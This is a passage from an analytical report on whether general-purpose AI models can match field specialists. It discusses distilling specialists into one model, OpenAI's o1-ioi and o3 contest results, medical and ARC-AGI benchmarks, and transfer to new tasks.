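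Once the specialists were trained, distillation reached its final level after about 25,000 samples of instruction following and 30,000 of software engineering, while joint training needed 150,000 to 180,000 samples in each field to get near a comparable level. But the total for distillation also includes training the specialists, which took about 175,000 samples each for mathematics and instruction following and 150,000 for software. If distilling mathematics took about as many samples as each of the other two fields, combining the specialists added less than a fifth to the samples used to train them. Relative to the compute for training all three specialists, this implies a multiple of roughly 1.2 for distillation and 1 for joint training. These multiples are rough because they assume a long software repair takes no more compute than a short answer.

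Distillation can also reduce the human labour of building a generalist. Each team can choose its own training method, and a laboratory with enough staff and computers could develop many specialists in parallel. If a run fails, the laboratory has to restart training only in that field, whereas a failure in joint training means restarting it in every field. However, the laboratory would have to repeat the distillation to add a new specialist.

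A second round brought the generalist still closer to the first specialists. Ma and colleagues used the combined model as the starting point for new mathematics and instruction-following specialists, which raised the average to 1.030, and then distilled those into a new generalist. It scored 0.986 on the original scale, nearly matching the first specialists but falling further short of the improved ones.

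### Agents trained together and apart

In *SEAgent*, too, the generalist distilled from specialists was the better one. Its training also ended with joint reinforcement learning, so joint training wasn't harmful in itself, but it seems to have worked better once the model had the specialists' skills.

*AgentRM* (2025) took another approach, using a single policy (the model that chooses the actions) for three tasks and a separate reward model to help select good actions. The reward model's contribution makes it hard to tell how much the policy gained or lost from sharing its weights among the tasks, so the result doesn't settle whether three separate policies would have done better.

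### A stronger teacher can be worse

Distilling from a stronger model can produce a worse student. When Ma and colleagues replaced their mathematics specialist with Qwen3-235B-A22B, a larger model that is better at mathematics, the student's average score fell from 0.937 to 0.600. Its mathematics score ended up slightly below where it had started.

The result was much worse with a different version of the loss that compares only the teacher's 64 most likely tokens. Training broke down after about 18 steps, the student solved fewer than 1% of the competition problems, and the average normalised score was −1.190. The same loss had worked well with the original specialist, where the average was 0.909.

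This is probably because the larger model writes differently from the student. At the start of training, its divergence from the student was about 0.19 per token, compared with 0.04 for the specialist trained from the student's own starting model. The student often wrote text that the larger model rated as unlikely, so most of the feedback was about what to avoid. A specialist trained from the same starting model already gives most tokens similar probabilities to the student's, and differs mainly where it has learned something.

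This limits which specialists a developer can combine. A company could not take the best mathematics model and the best programming model on the market and expect on-policy distillation to work. There may be ways around the problem. Chang and colleagues point out that when the teachers come from separate projects, some developers first fine-tune the student briefly on the teachers' answers.

### A 309-billion-parameter test

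Xiaomi also used on-policy distillation to build MiMo-V2-Flash. It has 309 billion parameters but activates only 15 billion for each token, a design known as a mixture of experts. (These "experts" are parts of one network, not specialists in the sense used here.) Ma and colleagues published the scores of the starting model, the specialists and the combined model. The last column applies their normalised score to each test.

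| Test | Skill | Starting model | Specialist | Combined model | Normalised score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | Competition mathematics | 89.3 | 93.9 | 94.1 | 1.04 |
| HMMT 2025 | Competition mathematics | 76.9 | 82.6 | 84.4 | 1.32 |
| LiveCodeBench | Programming | 77.5 | 82.6 | 83.2 | 1.12 |
| IFBench | Instruction following | 55.4 | 68.9 | 66.7 | 0.84 |
| SWE-bench Verified | Repairing software | 67.8 | 74.2 | 73.4 | 0.88 |
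| τ²-Bench | Tool use with a simulated user | 75.9 | 79.6 | 80.3 | 1.19 |
| τ²-Bench Telecom | The same, in telecoms support | 92.7 | 95.0 | 95.3 | 1.13 |

The combined model did better than the specialists on five tests and worse on two. Its generality cost is about −0.1 points, so combining the specialists lost almost nothing on average. Three of the tests measure agents that act over many steps, so the result is more relevant to forecasts about agents than one based only on question-and-answer tests.

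Distillation alone may not have achieved this. Xiaomi's *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026) describes the student as learning from both the specialists' feedback on each token and a reward for a correct final result. The reward may explain how the student overtook the specialists, since students seldom surpass their teachers by imitation alone. Ma and colleagues didn't test the rival methods on the larger model, so nobody knows whether joint training would have done as well.

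According to the technical report's abstract, the method lets the student "perfectly master teacher expertise". The published scores are good but don't support "perfectly", because they include a 2.2-point loss in instruction following.

### What other developers report

Several other developers now build their models from specialists, though their reports include fewer measurements of what is lost in combining them. DeepSeek (2025) describes training specialists for DeepSeek-V3.2 in six fields: mathematics, programming, logical reasoning, general agent work, programming agents and search agents. The process also covered writing and question answering. Each specialist started from the same base model, underwent extensive reinforcement learning, and then generated training data for the final model.

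DeepSeek says that models trained on this data performed "only marginally below" the specialists, and that further reinforcement learning effectively removed the gap. This matches Xiaomi's results, but DeepSeek gives no figures, so the size of the initial gap is unclear.

The report is more specific about how the tasks were made. For general agent work, an AI agent built the training environments. Given a category such as trip planning, it collected data from the internet, stored it in a database and wrote tools for using it. It then wrote a problem, a solution and a program to check answers, and made the problem harder in stages. One example is planning a three-day trip from Hangzhou with no repeated hotel or restaurant and a food budget that depends on the price of the second night's hotel. DeepSeek kept only problems that its model solved at least once in 100 attempts, which left 1,827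 environments with 4,417 tasks.

DeepSeek had about 85,000 agent tasks for training, including 50,275 search tasks, 24,667 programming tasks and 5,908 tasks that involve running code. The rest, set in synthesised environments, were a small share of the total but seem to have been worth making. Reinforcement learning on them alone improved scores on three tests of tool use, while a model that had reinforcement learning only in search and programming didn't improve on those tests. Developers who combine specialists still need such tasks to train each one, but they can collect and use them one field at a time.

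DeepSeek finished training V3.2 with a stage of joint reinforcement learning, which it credited with balancing the different fields and avoiding the forgetting that often comes with training in stages. For its next model, DeepSeek-V4, it replaced that stage entirely with on-policy distillation from more than ten specialists (DeepSeek, 2026). DeepSeek says this largely avoids the losses common with weight merging and joint reinforcement learning, but it doesn't support that claim with scores for the specialists and the student model. Still, DeepSeek had used joint training successfully and put considerable engineering effort into replacing it, which is some evidence that distillation has practical advantages.

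Part of that expense comes from running so many specialists as teachers. The largest V4 model has 1.6 trillion parameters, and a specialist of similar size won't fit in memory alongside ten others. DeepSeek keeps the specialists in central storage, loads each one when it is needed to train the student, and sorts the training samples so that it swaps specialists less often. DeepSeek says the system can handle an effectively unlimited number of teachers.

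Upstage's *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a 250-billion-parameter model that combines twelve specialists by on-policy distillation, and *Motif 3* (2026) describes one that combines seven. Upstage reports that Solar Open 2 beats open models of similar size on a set of agent tests. That comparison doesn't show how much combining the specialists reduced performance, if at all, since the twelve specialists might have scored higher.

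These reports do show that the method works well enough for several companies to rely on it, and that it can combine ten or twelve specialists. That is far fewer than the 40 or more at which AutoMate's single model for robotic assembly stopped working, although AutoMate used a different method on a different kind of task.

### Does the method matter?

Xiaomi's comparison puts on-policy distillation well ahead of both weight merging and fine-tuning on specialists' answers. Later studies only partly agree.

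Chang and colleagues combined their five specialist models, one each for science, general questions about images, reading documents, using screens and understanding physical spaces. They ran each model on 19 tests and averaged the scores within each field, then across the five fields.

| Model | Average score |
|---|---|
| Base model | 58.1 |
| One model fine-tuned on all five fields | 65.9 |
| Best single specialist | 68.4 |
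| Equal-weight merge of the specialists | 67.6 |
| The merge after 50 steps of on-policy distillation | 69.8 |
| Best specialist in each field | 70.9 |

The merged model, with no further training, closed 74% of the gap between the base model and the best specialist in each field. Chang and colleagues needed 200 steps of distillation to bring the base model to the same level. Distilling into the merged model for 50 steps closed 92% of the gap, leaving a gap of 1.1 points. Those 50 steps took less than four hours on 24 GPUs.

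Equal-weight merging therefore did much better here than the plain average did in Xiaomi's test, even though it kept only a fifth of each specialist's changes. The specialists here probably overlapped more than Xiaomi's. Two of the five had started from models fine-tuned on several fields, so more than one specialist may have had some of the same improvements. Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026), whom Chang and colleagues cite, found that an equal merge of text specialists closed less than half the gap. *Branch and Consolidate* (2026) likewise describes merging as less reliable for large language models and uses it only to give distillation a better starting point.

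The table isn't a fair test of joint training, because every specialist went through reinforcement learning and the model fine-tuned on all five fields did not. That model's score of 65.9 may be due more to the missing stage than to any interference between fields.

Starting from the same merged model, the student in this study scored 69.8 when it wrote its own answers during training (on-policy distillation) and 68.6 when it trained on a fixed set of the specialists' answers. But Chang and colleagues cite a study of text specialists by Roy Xie and colleagues (2026), who found that training on fixed answers did as well as on-policy distillation once carefully tuned, and that weight merging recovered most of the gains.

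The two results may be compatible. *Branch and Consolidate* cites the same study as evidence that fixed answers can recover most of the gain when the specialists stay close to the student. In that case the student would rarely encounter situations that the specialists' answers don't cover, so exposure bias would do little harm. Researchers also often tune a method they propose more carefully than the methods they compare it with, so the 0.824 that Ma and colleagues measured for fine-tuning on fixed answers might have risen with more tuning.

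Several quite different methods recover most of what the specialists gained, including one that requires no training after the specialists are finished, so a forecaster doesn't need to know which is best. If on-policy distillation had a hidden flaw, developers could combine specialists in other ways and lose only somewhat more of those gains.

Chang and colleagues also found that the combined model beat the specialist at understanding physical spaces, scoring 57.1 to the specialist's 56.0. That specialist was the best of the five on two of the four tests, but the general-image specialist was better on a third and the document specialist on the fourth. The merged model had picked up some of each one's strengths, and distillation then improved it where the physical-spaces specialist was ahead. A dispatcher that sent all such requests to the physical-spaces specialist would not have benefited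 from the other specialists' strengths.

### The shared base model

All of these specialists began as the same general model. Xiaomi trained the base model for MiMo-V2-Flash on 27 trillion tokens of web pages, books, academic papers and code before training any specialists. Its mathematics specialist could already write software and follow instructions. Specialised training moved it only a short distance from the others, which appears to be why the methods that combine specialists work.

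The measured losses therefore cover only the last stage of training. A developer who already has a broad base model can give it several advanced skills at once and lose about 2 points or less by doing so. The studies don't measure how hard it was to make the base model broad, because none of them includes a comparison with models trained on one field alone from the start.

The last stage, post-training, also takes less computation than pretraining. DeepSeek says that V3.2's post-training, which includes all its reinforcement learning, used more than 10% as much computation as its pretraining. If the figure were exactly 10%, doubling post-training to combine the specialists would increase total computation by only 9%. As reinforcement learning takes up a larger share of training, inefficiency at this stage will add more to the total.

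Specialists with nothing in common are harder to combine. AlphaGo's weights have no counterparts in a language model, so the two models' weights can't be averaged. Their output probabilities can't be combined either, because AlphaGo assigns probabilities to board moves rather than words. A language model could still learn from recordings of AlphaGo's games, much as Gato learned from its Atari experts, but Gato performed far worse than those experts. If the first strong specialists in robotics or laboratory work have designs unlike a language model's, developers may have to train a generalist on those tasks largely from scratch.

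The tests also examine one field at a time. An engineer's job might involve reading a specification, doing the mathematics, writing the program and explaining it to a client. A model that matches a specialist at each of these tasks could still fail to combine them, or it could do better than any team of specialists because it doesn't have to hand the work over. Neither Xiaomi's scores nor those of Chang and colleagues show which is more likely.

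## Do general-purpose language models beat systems built for one field?

Xiaomi made its combined model and its specialists from the same base model, so the comparison between them was fairly even. A customer more often chooses between a finished system built for one field and the newest general-purpose language model. The general model now wins many such comparisons, including in programming, mathematics and medicine, but it is usually newer or larger than the specialist it beats. A specialist made from the same general model still tends to do better in its own field. Both patterns appear in the programming contest scores OpenAI published for a general model, a specialist made from it, and the general model that followed.

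### How OpenAI built a specialist for programming contests

In 2024, OpenAI entered a specialist system called o1-ioi in the International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), a yearly programming contest for school pupils. *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025) describes the system. OpenAI started with o1, a general model that reasons at length before it answers, and gave it more reinforcement learning on difficult programming problems. Engineers then designed a procedure for choosing which of the model's programs to submit.

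Contestants may submit only 50 programs per problem, and each problem consists of subtasks that earn separate points. The procedure worked on one subtask at a time:

1. The model wrote 10,000 candidate programs.
2. It wrote other programs to generate test inputs, and more to check that those inputs obeyed the problem's rules. The system kept 256 inputs that passed at least 75% of the checks.
3. The system ran the candidates on these inputs and grouped together the ones that gave identical outputs.
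4. It scored each group using a learned estimate of quality, errors on the generated inputs and failures on the contest's public tests. It deducted points for each program it had already submitted from that group.
5. It submitted programs from the best group, and worked through the subtasks in turn from the hardest.

The engineers tuned the scoring on problems from earlier olympiads, so the procedure was highly specific to this contest.

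OpenAI also tested the models in simulated contests from Codeforces, a website that rates programmers on a scale like the one for chess players.

| System | Codeforces rating | Percentile among competitors |
|---|---|---|
| o1 | 1673 | 89 |
| o1-ioi, extra training only | 1807 | 93 |
| o1-ioi, also rejecting programs that failed public tests | 2092 | 96 |
| o1-ioi with the full procedure | 2214 | 98 |
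| o3 | 2724 | 99.8 |

Specialisation raised the rating by 541 points. The extra training accounted for 134 of these points and the selection procedure for the other 407. More than half of the total gain came from discarding programs that failed the public tests.

At the olympiad itself, o1-ioi scored 213 points out of 600, which put it in the 49th percentile. Choosing among its programs at random would have scored 156 on average. When OpenAI later allowed it 10,000 submissions per problem, it scored 362, just above the gold-medal threshold of about 360. The model had written enough correct programs for a gold medal, but its selection procedure couldn't find them within 50 submissions.

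### How o3 overtook it

OpenAI's next general model, o3, was trained with more reinforcement learning and used no procedure designed for the IOI. It scored 395.64 points on the same six problems. For each problem, OpenAI generated 1,024 solutions and submitted the 50 that took the model the most computation to produce.

Training apparently taught o3 to do some of the engineers' work. On problems where answers were hard to check, o3 often wrote a slow but simple program and compared the program's outputs with those of its faster solution. This is encouraging for general agents, because some of the expert labour that goes into a specialist may not be needed again for its successor.

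The comparison doesn't show that a generalist beats an equally well-resourced specialist. OpenAI attributes o3's improvement to further reinforcement learning, so o3 had more computation behind it as well as being newer. OpenAI tested it on the IOI problems after the event, using a version with newer training data than the one tested on Codeforces. OpenAI says the data ended before the olympiad and that a search found no leaked problems. It also doesn't report results for o3 combined with a procedure like o1-ioi's, which might have scored higher still.

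Some simple arithmetic separates the two effects. If $G_1$ is the old general model's rating, $S_1$ the specialist's and $G_2$ the new general model's, then

$$G_2 - S_1 = (G_2 - G_1) - (S_1 - G_1)$$

On Codeforces, the step from o1 to o3 added 1,051 rating points, and specialising o1 into o1-ioi added 541, about half as much. This left o3 510 points ahead of o1-ioi. By the standard formula for chess ratings, o3 should therefore beat o1-ioi about 95% of the time. But the like-for-like comparison is between o1 and o1-ioi, and the specialist, o1-ioi, won that easily.

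The o3 model also scored 22.8 percentage points higher than o1 on a test of repairing real software, so its ability was not limited to programming contests. Programming was still an important part of its training, though, and a general model can be trained in a field as intensively as any specialist.

### The Mathematical Olympiad in 2024 and 2025

In mathematics, too, general models overtook specialists within about a year. Google DeepMind's entry for the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) combined AlphaProof, which wrote proofs in a formal language that lets a computer check every step, with AlphaGeometry 2, which handled geometry. Together they finished one point short of a gold medal, according to *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (2026).

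AlphaGeometry 2 pairs a language model, which helps guide the search for a proof, with a program that applies the rules of geometry. Chervonyi, Le and Luong (2025) report in *Gold-medalist Performance in Solving Olympiad Geometry with AlphaGeometry2* that it had surpassed the average gold medallist in geometry. But it could only attempt problems that could be expressed in its special language. The developers extended that language to cover problems with moving objects and equations between angles or distances, which raised its coverage of IMO geometry problems since 2000 from 66% to 88%. They were still working on a version that could reliably start from a problem written in ordinary language.

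At the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, Google's Gemini Deep Think and an experimental OpenAI model read the problems and wrote their proofs in ordinary language. Both earned full marks on five of the six problems and reached the gold-medal standard. They didn't need a separate language for geometry, so people didn't have to extend one before the models could attempt more kinds of problems.

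The problems differed between the two years, so the systems' scores aren't directly comparable. Not every general model did well on its own. *Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline* (2025) cites evaluations in which leading models failed to earn even a bronze medal. The paper's pipeline reached gold by repeatedly checking and correcting general models' proofs. It worked with different models, which makes it less specialised than AlphaGeometry 2, but people still had to design it, as they had for o1-ioi.

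Developers also still train general models specifically for the olympiad. *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* describes doing this with Nemotron, Nvidia's family of language models. The 2025 results are therefore good evidence that a mathematics system can win gold without using a formal language, but much weaker evidence that it can win without intensive training in mathematics.

### Finance and medicine

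Early specialist models in finance and medicine often did worse than larger general models. In 2023, Bloomberg introduced BloombergGPT, a language model trained on a mixture of financial and general text, and GPT-4 soon did better on several public tests of financial language. In medicine, *MedTextWeaver* (2026) cites a finding that GPT-4 beat human doctors and two medical models, Meditron-7B and BioMistral-7B. Both medical models had about 7 billion parameters and were trained with far less computation than GPT-4, so the result is weak evidence about whether medical training helps.

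A better test compares each medical model with the general model it was built from. *Medmarks* (Warner, Grandhi and colleagues, 2026) ran 61 models on 30 medical tests and ranked them by win rate, or how often each model outperformed the others. The table shows three such pairs on the 19 tests whose answers a program can check.

| General model | Win rate | Medical model made from it | Win rate |
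|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.321 | MedGemma 4B | 0.378 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.461 | MedGemma 27B | 0.502 |
| Qwen3 235B Thinking | 0.603 | Baichuan-M3 | 0.598 |

Medical training clearly helped both Gemma models. Baichuan-M3 did slightly worse than its base model here but scored higher on tests with open-ended answers (0.568 to 0.516). Warner and colleagues give two sets of figures for AntAngelMed and its base model; one implies a moderate gain and the other almost none.

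The best general models still came first overall. Gemini 3 Pro led the checkable tests with a win rate of 0.663, and GPT-5.2 led the open-ended ones with 0.639. Baichuan-M3 came eighth on the checkable tests and third on the open-ended ones. So medical training usually improved a model, but not enough to make up for starting from a weaker one. *LiveMedBench* (2026) found a much wider gap between the top model and the smaller specialists. GPT-5.2 scored 39.2%, while MedGemma 27B scored 5.9%, about the same as the general-purpose Gemini 2.5 Flash.

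General models can beat medical models of similar size. *Medical Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2026) found that medical training improved two small models by about 17% and 20% relative to their base models, but Qwen3-8B, a general model of similar size with no medical tuning, had the highest average. Warner and colleagues likewise found that the general Qwen3 30B narrowly beat Baichuan-M2, an older medical model with 32 billion parameters, on the checkable tests but lost on the open-ended ones. A specialist can therefore fall behind simply because its developers started from an older base model, and they can often fix that by repeating the medical training on a newer one.

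Extra training in a field can also make a model worse at it. In *Domain-Specific Jargon in Large Language Models* (2026), a medical version of Llama 3.1 8B understood medical jargon less well than its general counterpart and was more overconfident about it. Results also depend on what is measured. *A Novel Evaluation Benchmark for Medical LLMs* (2025) scored safety separately from effectiveness, and every general model did worse on safety. MedGPT, a specialist model designed with safety in mind, scored well on both. A hospital might reasonably prefer such a system even if a general model answers more exam questions correctly.

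### Tiny networks that solve puzzles

Specialist systems briefly beat much larger language models on ARC-AGI, the puzzle test that grew out of Chollet's work on intelligence. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids that follow a hidden rule. The solver has two attempts to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) reports that each puzzle in the harder second version, ARC-AGI-2, was solved by at least two ordinary people without training.

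*Less is More* (Jolicoeur-Martineau, 2025) introduced the Tiny Recursive Model, a network with two layers and 7 million parameters. It starts with a rough answer and a set of numbers that serve as working notes. It updates the notes several times, uses them to revise the answer, and repeats this for up to 16 rounds. Reusing the same weights each time lets a small network do a lot of computation. The model solved 45% of the ARC-AGI-1 puzzles and 8% of the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles. It outperformed most language models of the time, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, with less than 0.01% as many parameters.

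The method depends on preparation that a person solving the puzzle doesn't need. The network trains on the example pairs from the test puzzles, but never on the answers it has to produce. It learns a separate list of numbers to identify each puzzle, so an unfamiliar puzzle requires more training. Developers also make altered copies of every test grid by rotating it, reflecting it and swapping its colours. *Tiny Recursive Reasoning with Mamba-2 Attention Hybrid* (2026) reports about 880 altered copies per grid. The network solves each copy and submits its two most common answers as its two attempts.

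*ARC-AGI Without Pretraining* (Liao and Gu, 2025) describes an even narrower system, CompressARC, which solved 20% of the ARC-AGI-1 puzzles. It has 76,000 parameters and starts from random weights for every puzzle. It trains only on that puzzle, by searching for the most compact description of it. Each puzzle took about 20 minutes on an ordinary graphics card.

These networks have since improved. *What Limits Recursive Reasoning Models* (Shakhvalieva, Kharchev and colleagues, 2026) presents one with 13.6 million parameters. But language models have improved much faster.

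| System | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 |
|---|---|---|
| CompressARC (2025) | 20% | 4% |
| Tiny Recursive Model (2025) | 45% | 8% |
| Shakhvalieva and colleagues' network (2026) | 59.5% | 11.7% |
| NVARC, winner of the 2025 ARC Prize contest | – | 24% |
| Gemini 3 Pro (2025) | – | 31% |
| Gemini 3 Pro with an added refinement procedure (2025) | – | 54% |
| GPT-5.6 (2026) | over 90% | over 90% |

The GPT-5.6 figures come from *OpenAI GPT-5.6* in The Algorithmic Bridge, a commentator's newsletter. The systems were not all tested on the same puzzles, so small differences in the table mean little. Other small networks have reportedly scored somewhat higher, and *Simpler Tiny Recursive Models* (2026) cites one that reached 16% on ARC-AGI-2. But the gap between 16% and over 90% is far too wide for different puzzles to explain. General models have since made large gains on the interactive ARC-AGI-3 too.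 ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives a score of 62.7% for that model.

Chollet and colleagues doubt that the language models' scores reflect reasoning ability alone. They argue that the models reason well only about subjects their training covered, which allows a new kind of contamination even though the official puzzles are unpublished. If so, the general models have also partly specialised in these puzzles. Their scores would then be weaker evidence that they can learn something truly new, but this would not restore the small networks' lead, since those networks trained directly on the example pairs.

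Small networks keep a clearer advantage on fixed tasks with a single format. Shakhvalieva and colleagues' design solved 98.4% of a set of hard Sudokus and 84.7% of a set of mazes, while Qwen3.6-27B, a general model about 2,000 times as large, solved none of either. The researchers had not trained Qwen on these puzzles, and it might have done much better if allowed to write and run a program. They trained a new set of weights for each kind of task, so the results come from separate specialists with the same design.

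### When cost favours a specialist

A specialist can also be worth using if it is worse but much cheaper. NVARC cost $0.20 per ARC-AGI-2 puzzle in the 2025 contest, compared with $0.81 for Gemini 3 Pro. Adding the refinement procedure raised Gemini's score by 23 points but also raised its cost to $31 per puzzle. *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents* describes a small network that Vakde trained from scratch in an hour and a half on one graphics card. The whole run cost less than Gemini 3 Pro did on a single ARC-AGI-2 puzzle.

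This kind of advantage may not last either. The Algorithmic Bridge describes GPT-5.6's cost per puzzle as negligible. These prices also leave out the cost of designing a specialist, collecting its data and maintaining it. That cost is easier to justify for a task a company performs millions of times than for one that comes up once a week.

Developers of general models also sell some narrower ones. According to PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*, Meta offers Muse Ember at $0.10 per million input tokens for repetitive agent work, while a larger model does the planning. OpenAI restricts GPT-6 Cyber to approved security customers. Price and control of access seem to be the reasons for offering these narrower models, so their existence isn't evidence that one large model couldn't do the same work.

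In programming, by contrast, developers have moved from specialist models toward general ones. DeepSeek merged its chat and coding models in 2024 to make DeepSeek-V2.5, and it used later programming specialists as teacher models for its main model. Xiaomi's combined model scored within a point of its specialists on both programming problems and software repair. With differences that small, a developer has little reason to maintain a separate coding model for its performance alone.

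### Chess, proteins and the weather

Specialists have the most secure lead in work that is very unlike writing text. Stockfish, a leading chess program, can examine millions of positions a second, whereas a language model produces its reasoning one token at a time. AlphaFold predicts the positions of a protein's atoms from its sequence of amino acids. Machine-learning weather models such as Google DeepMind's GraphCast use measurements from around the globe to predict the state of the atmosphere hours or days later.

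Broad knowledge of language probably helps little with these calculations, just as training on text and images didn't help Gato balance a pole on a cart. A developer could train one network on language, proteins and weather together, but has little incentive to do so while good specialists exist. The fact that specialists still lead is therefore only weak evidence that a generalist couldn't match them. They may still lead just because a general agent can use them instead of learning to do the calculations itself.

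### When does using a specialist count as generality?

Shakhvalieva and colleagues suggest that language models could call their small networks as tools. Such an agent would not strictly be a generalist, but a user might not care if it called the tool at the right times, gave it the right input and detected wrong outputs. Errors at these steps reduce the benefit. If an agent copied 90% of Sudokus correctly into the network's format, and the network solved 98.4% of the correctly copied puzzles, the agent would succeed about 89% of the time.

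For forecasting, it matters more who builds the tools that agents will need in new fields. An agent that plays chess by calling Stockfish relies on decades of human work, and it has no such help in a field where nobody has built an equivalent. If agents got all their abilities from such tools, general-purpose agents would arrive only as fast as people could build specialist systems.

An agent that writes its own tools differs from one that gets them from engineers, because the ability to make them is in its own weights. When o3 wrote a simple program to check a faster one, it did for itself part of what engineers had done for o1-ioi. This should count as generality, even though the checking program performs part of the task.

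An agent might also train its own specialists. Vakde's network took so little time and money to train that an agent able to set up such a run could afford to do it for many tasks. But ARC-AGI provides neatly formatted examples with known answers, and most jobs don't, so the agent would also have to find or create the training data. If it could do that reliably in unfamiliar fields, people would no longer have to build each specialist, and the distinction between one model and many specialists would matter much less for timelines.

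## Does skill on many trained tasks carry over to new ones?

A generalist can match every specialist on the tasks it was trained on and still fail at a new one. In the extreme case, a program could memorise the right response to every situation in its training data and fail in any other. Tests on held-out tasks show that real generalists do better than this. Their skill usually carries over to new tasks that closely resemble the trained ones, but much less predictably to other kinds. The best language models can now work out unfamiliar puzzle games in fewer moves than a typical person, yet training a smaller model in mathematics can make it worse at following instructions.

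An agent's score on a held-out task doesn't show by itself how much the earlier training helped, because some new tasks are easy. Measuring that requires a second agent with the same experience of the new task but no earlier training:

$$T(k) = S_{\text{trained}}(k) - S_{\text{untrained}}(k)$$

Here $k$ is the amount of experience, such as five demonstrations, and each $S$ is an agent's score on the new task. $T$ is zero if training on the earlier tasks didn't help, as with Gato on the game Boxing, and negative if it lowered the score.

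### Looking up the nearest demonstration

Sridhar, Dutta and colleagues (2024), in *REGENT*, built an agent that consults demonstrations while it plays. They started with a method that involves no training at all. It compares the current situation with every situation in a few expert demonstrations, finds the closest one and copies the expert's action. REGENT adds a transformer that receives the 19 closest situations and the actions taken in them. The transformer practised using such examples on 145 tasks from Atari, BabyAI, Meta-World and a set of simulated bodies. The agent then mixes the two sources of advice:

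$$\pi = e^{-10d}\,\pi_{\text{copy}} + \left(1 - e^{-10d}\right)\pi_{\text{network}}$$

The distance $d$ to the nearest demonstrated situation runs from 0 to 1. At a distance of 0.02, copying gets 82% of the weight, and at 0.3 it gets 5%. Without this mixture, REGENT did no better than random play in new environments.

The table compares it with the Jack of All Trades agent, an open reproduction of Gato. Sridhar and colleagues retrained Jack of All Trades on the same data. A score of 0 corresponds to random play and 1 to the expert's performance.

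| New task | Demonstrations | Jack of All Trades | Copying alone | REGENT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ms. Pac-Man (Atari) | 5 | 0.00 | 0.68 | 0.81 |
| Alien (Atari) | 5 | 0.00 | 0.05 | 0.08 |
| Pong (Atari) | 7 | 0.00 | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| Inserting an object by robot hand (Meta-World) | 25 | 0.01 | 0.27 | 0.62 |
| Picking from a bin (Meta-World) | 25 | 0.00 | 0.33 | 0.31 |
| Mean of eight tasks at four amounts of data | | 0.02 | 0.47 | 0.60 |

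The Jack of All Trades agent had no access to the demonstrations in these runs. Its mean score rose to 0.17 when it could look them up as REGENT does, but only to 0.03 when Sridhar and colleagues fine-tuned all its weights on them. On four new Procgen games, with four demonstrations per game, REGENT also beat an earlier agent that learns from demonstrations in its input. The margin was large in Plunder (12.3 points to 2.5) and small in Jumper (5.4 to 4.7).

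The measured benefit of REGENT's 145 training tasks depends on the baseline. Compared with a network trained from scratch on the same demonstrations, which averaged 0.004, $T$ is about 0.60. Compared with a lookup rule that only copies from the demonstrations, $T$ is only 0.13. Most of REGENT's score therefore came from this rule, which learned nothing from other tasks. The rule works only if someone who can already do the task has recorded a demonstration.

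Performance also fell as the new tasks became less like the old ones. With 20 demonstrations, REGENT scored as well on new levels of Leaper, a Procgen game it had trained on, as on familiar levels, but in Dodgeball it scored half as much. With a new simulated body, a one-legged hopper, it scored 0.01, while copying alone scored between 0.21 and 0.26, so the earlier training had hurt its performance. Every method struggled with two Atari games that last about ten times as long as Pong.

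### Practising how to learn

An agent that could experiment for itself wouldn't need demonstrations. In *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space*, DeepMind's Adaptive Agents Team (2023) trained an agent, AdA, to do this in a simulated 3D world with more than $10^{40}$ possible tasks. A generator builds each task from a landscape, objects, a goal and rules. For example, a rule might replace a yellow sphere and a black cube with a purple cube when the two come close together. The generator can hide all or part of a rule, so that the agent has to discover it by trying things.

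Each attempt lasts 10 to 40 seconds, after which the world resets but the agent keeps its memory. During training, the agent got up to six attempts at a task. It could use what it learned on earlier attempts in later ones, so training rewarded useful experiments. This is meta-reinforcement learning, in which slow changes to the weights produce an agent that can learn quickly without changing them further.

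Most randomly chosen tasks were too easy or too hard for AdA to learn anything from. The team discarded a task if AdA's results were too similar to those of an agent that stood still, and it kept an archive of the tasks on which AdA seemed to have the most room to improve. A 23-million-parameter teacher network also guided a 265-million-parameter student for its first four billion training steps.

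AdA found solutions to held-out tasks, some of them designed by hand, within minutes, about as fast as trained human players. It improved with a larger network, a longer memory and a richer set of training tasks. An ordinary recurrent network, which compresses its whole past into a fixed-size set of numbers, could not adapt in this world.

AdA is better evidence than Gato of generality in McCarthy's sense, since it learned new tasks by itself and without fine-tuning. But its $10^{40}$ tasks are less varied than they sound, because they all share the same camera, controls and form of rules. AdA's success therefore fits Baxter's theory that good features carry over to new tasks of the same kind. A developer who wanted similar results in office work would need a generator of office tasks with hidden rules and automatic scoring. DeepSeek's 1,827 synthesised environments are a small step towards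 one.

### Does mathematics training help with anything else?

Researchers have tested transfer in language models by training them in one field and measuring the effect on others. Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, used reinforcement learning to train Qwen3-14B-Base, a model with 14 billion parameters, on mathematics problems alone. Its score rose from 29.7% to 40.6% on the programming test LiveCodeBench and from 42.6% to 57.7% on graduate-level science questions. A second copy was trained to imitate a stronger model's solutions to the same problems. It improved nearly as much in mathematics, but its programming score fell to 21.9% and its score for following instructions fell from 69.2% to 42.3%.

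Huan and colleagues concluded that reinforcement learning generalises well and imitation often does not. Results from *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, October 2026) make the claim about reinforcement learning look too optimistic. Cheng, Huang and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train the same base model, and also Google's Gemma 3 12B, on 48,000 mathematics problems. The table shows scores on ten of their 18 tests, in per cent, before and after training.

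| Test | Qwen3 14B | Gemma 3 12B |
|---|---|---|
| MATH500 (mathematics) | 75.5 → 87.4 | 80.9 → 82.9 |
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 14.3 → 33.1 | 25.9 → 28.4 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 29.4 → 35.3 | 30.5 → 30.8 |
| CodeContests (programming) | 21.0 → 23.6 | 24.4 → 21.0 |
| GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science) | 42.4 → 47.3 | 38.1 → 35.9 |
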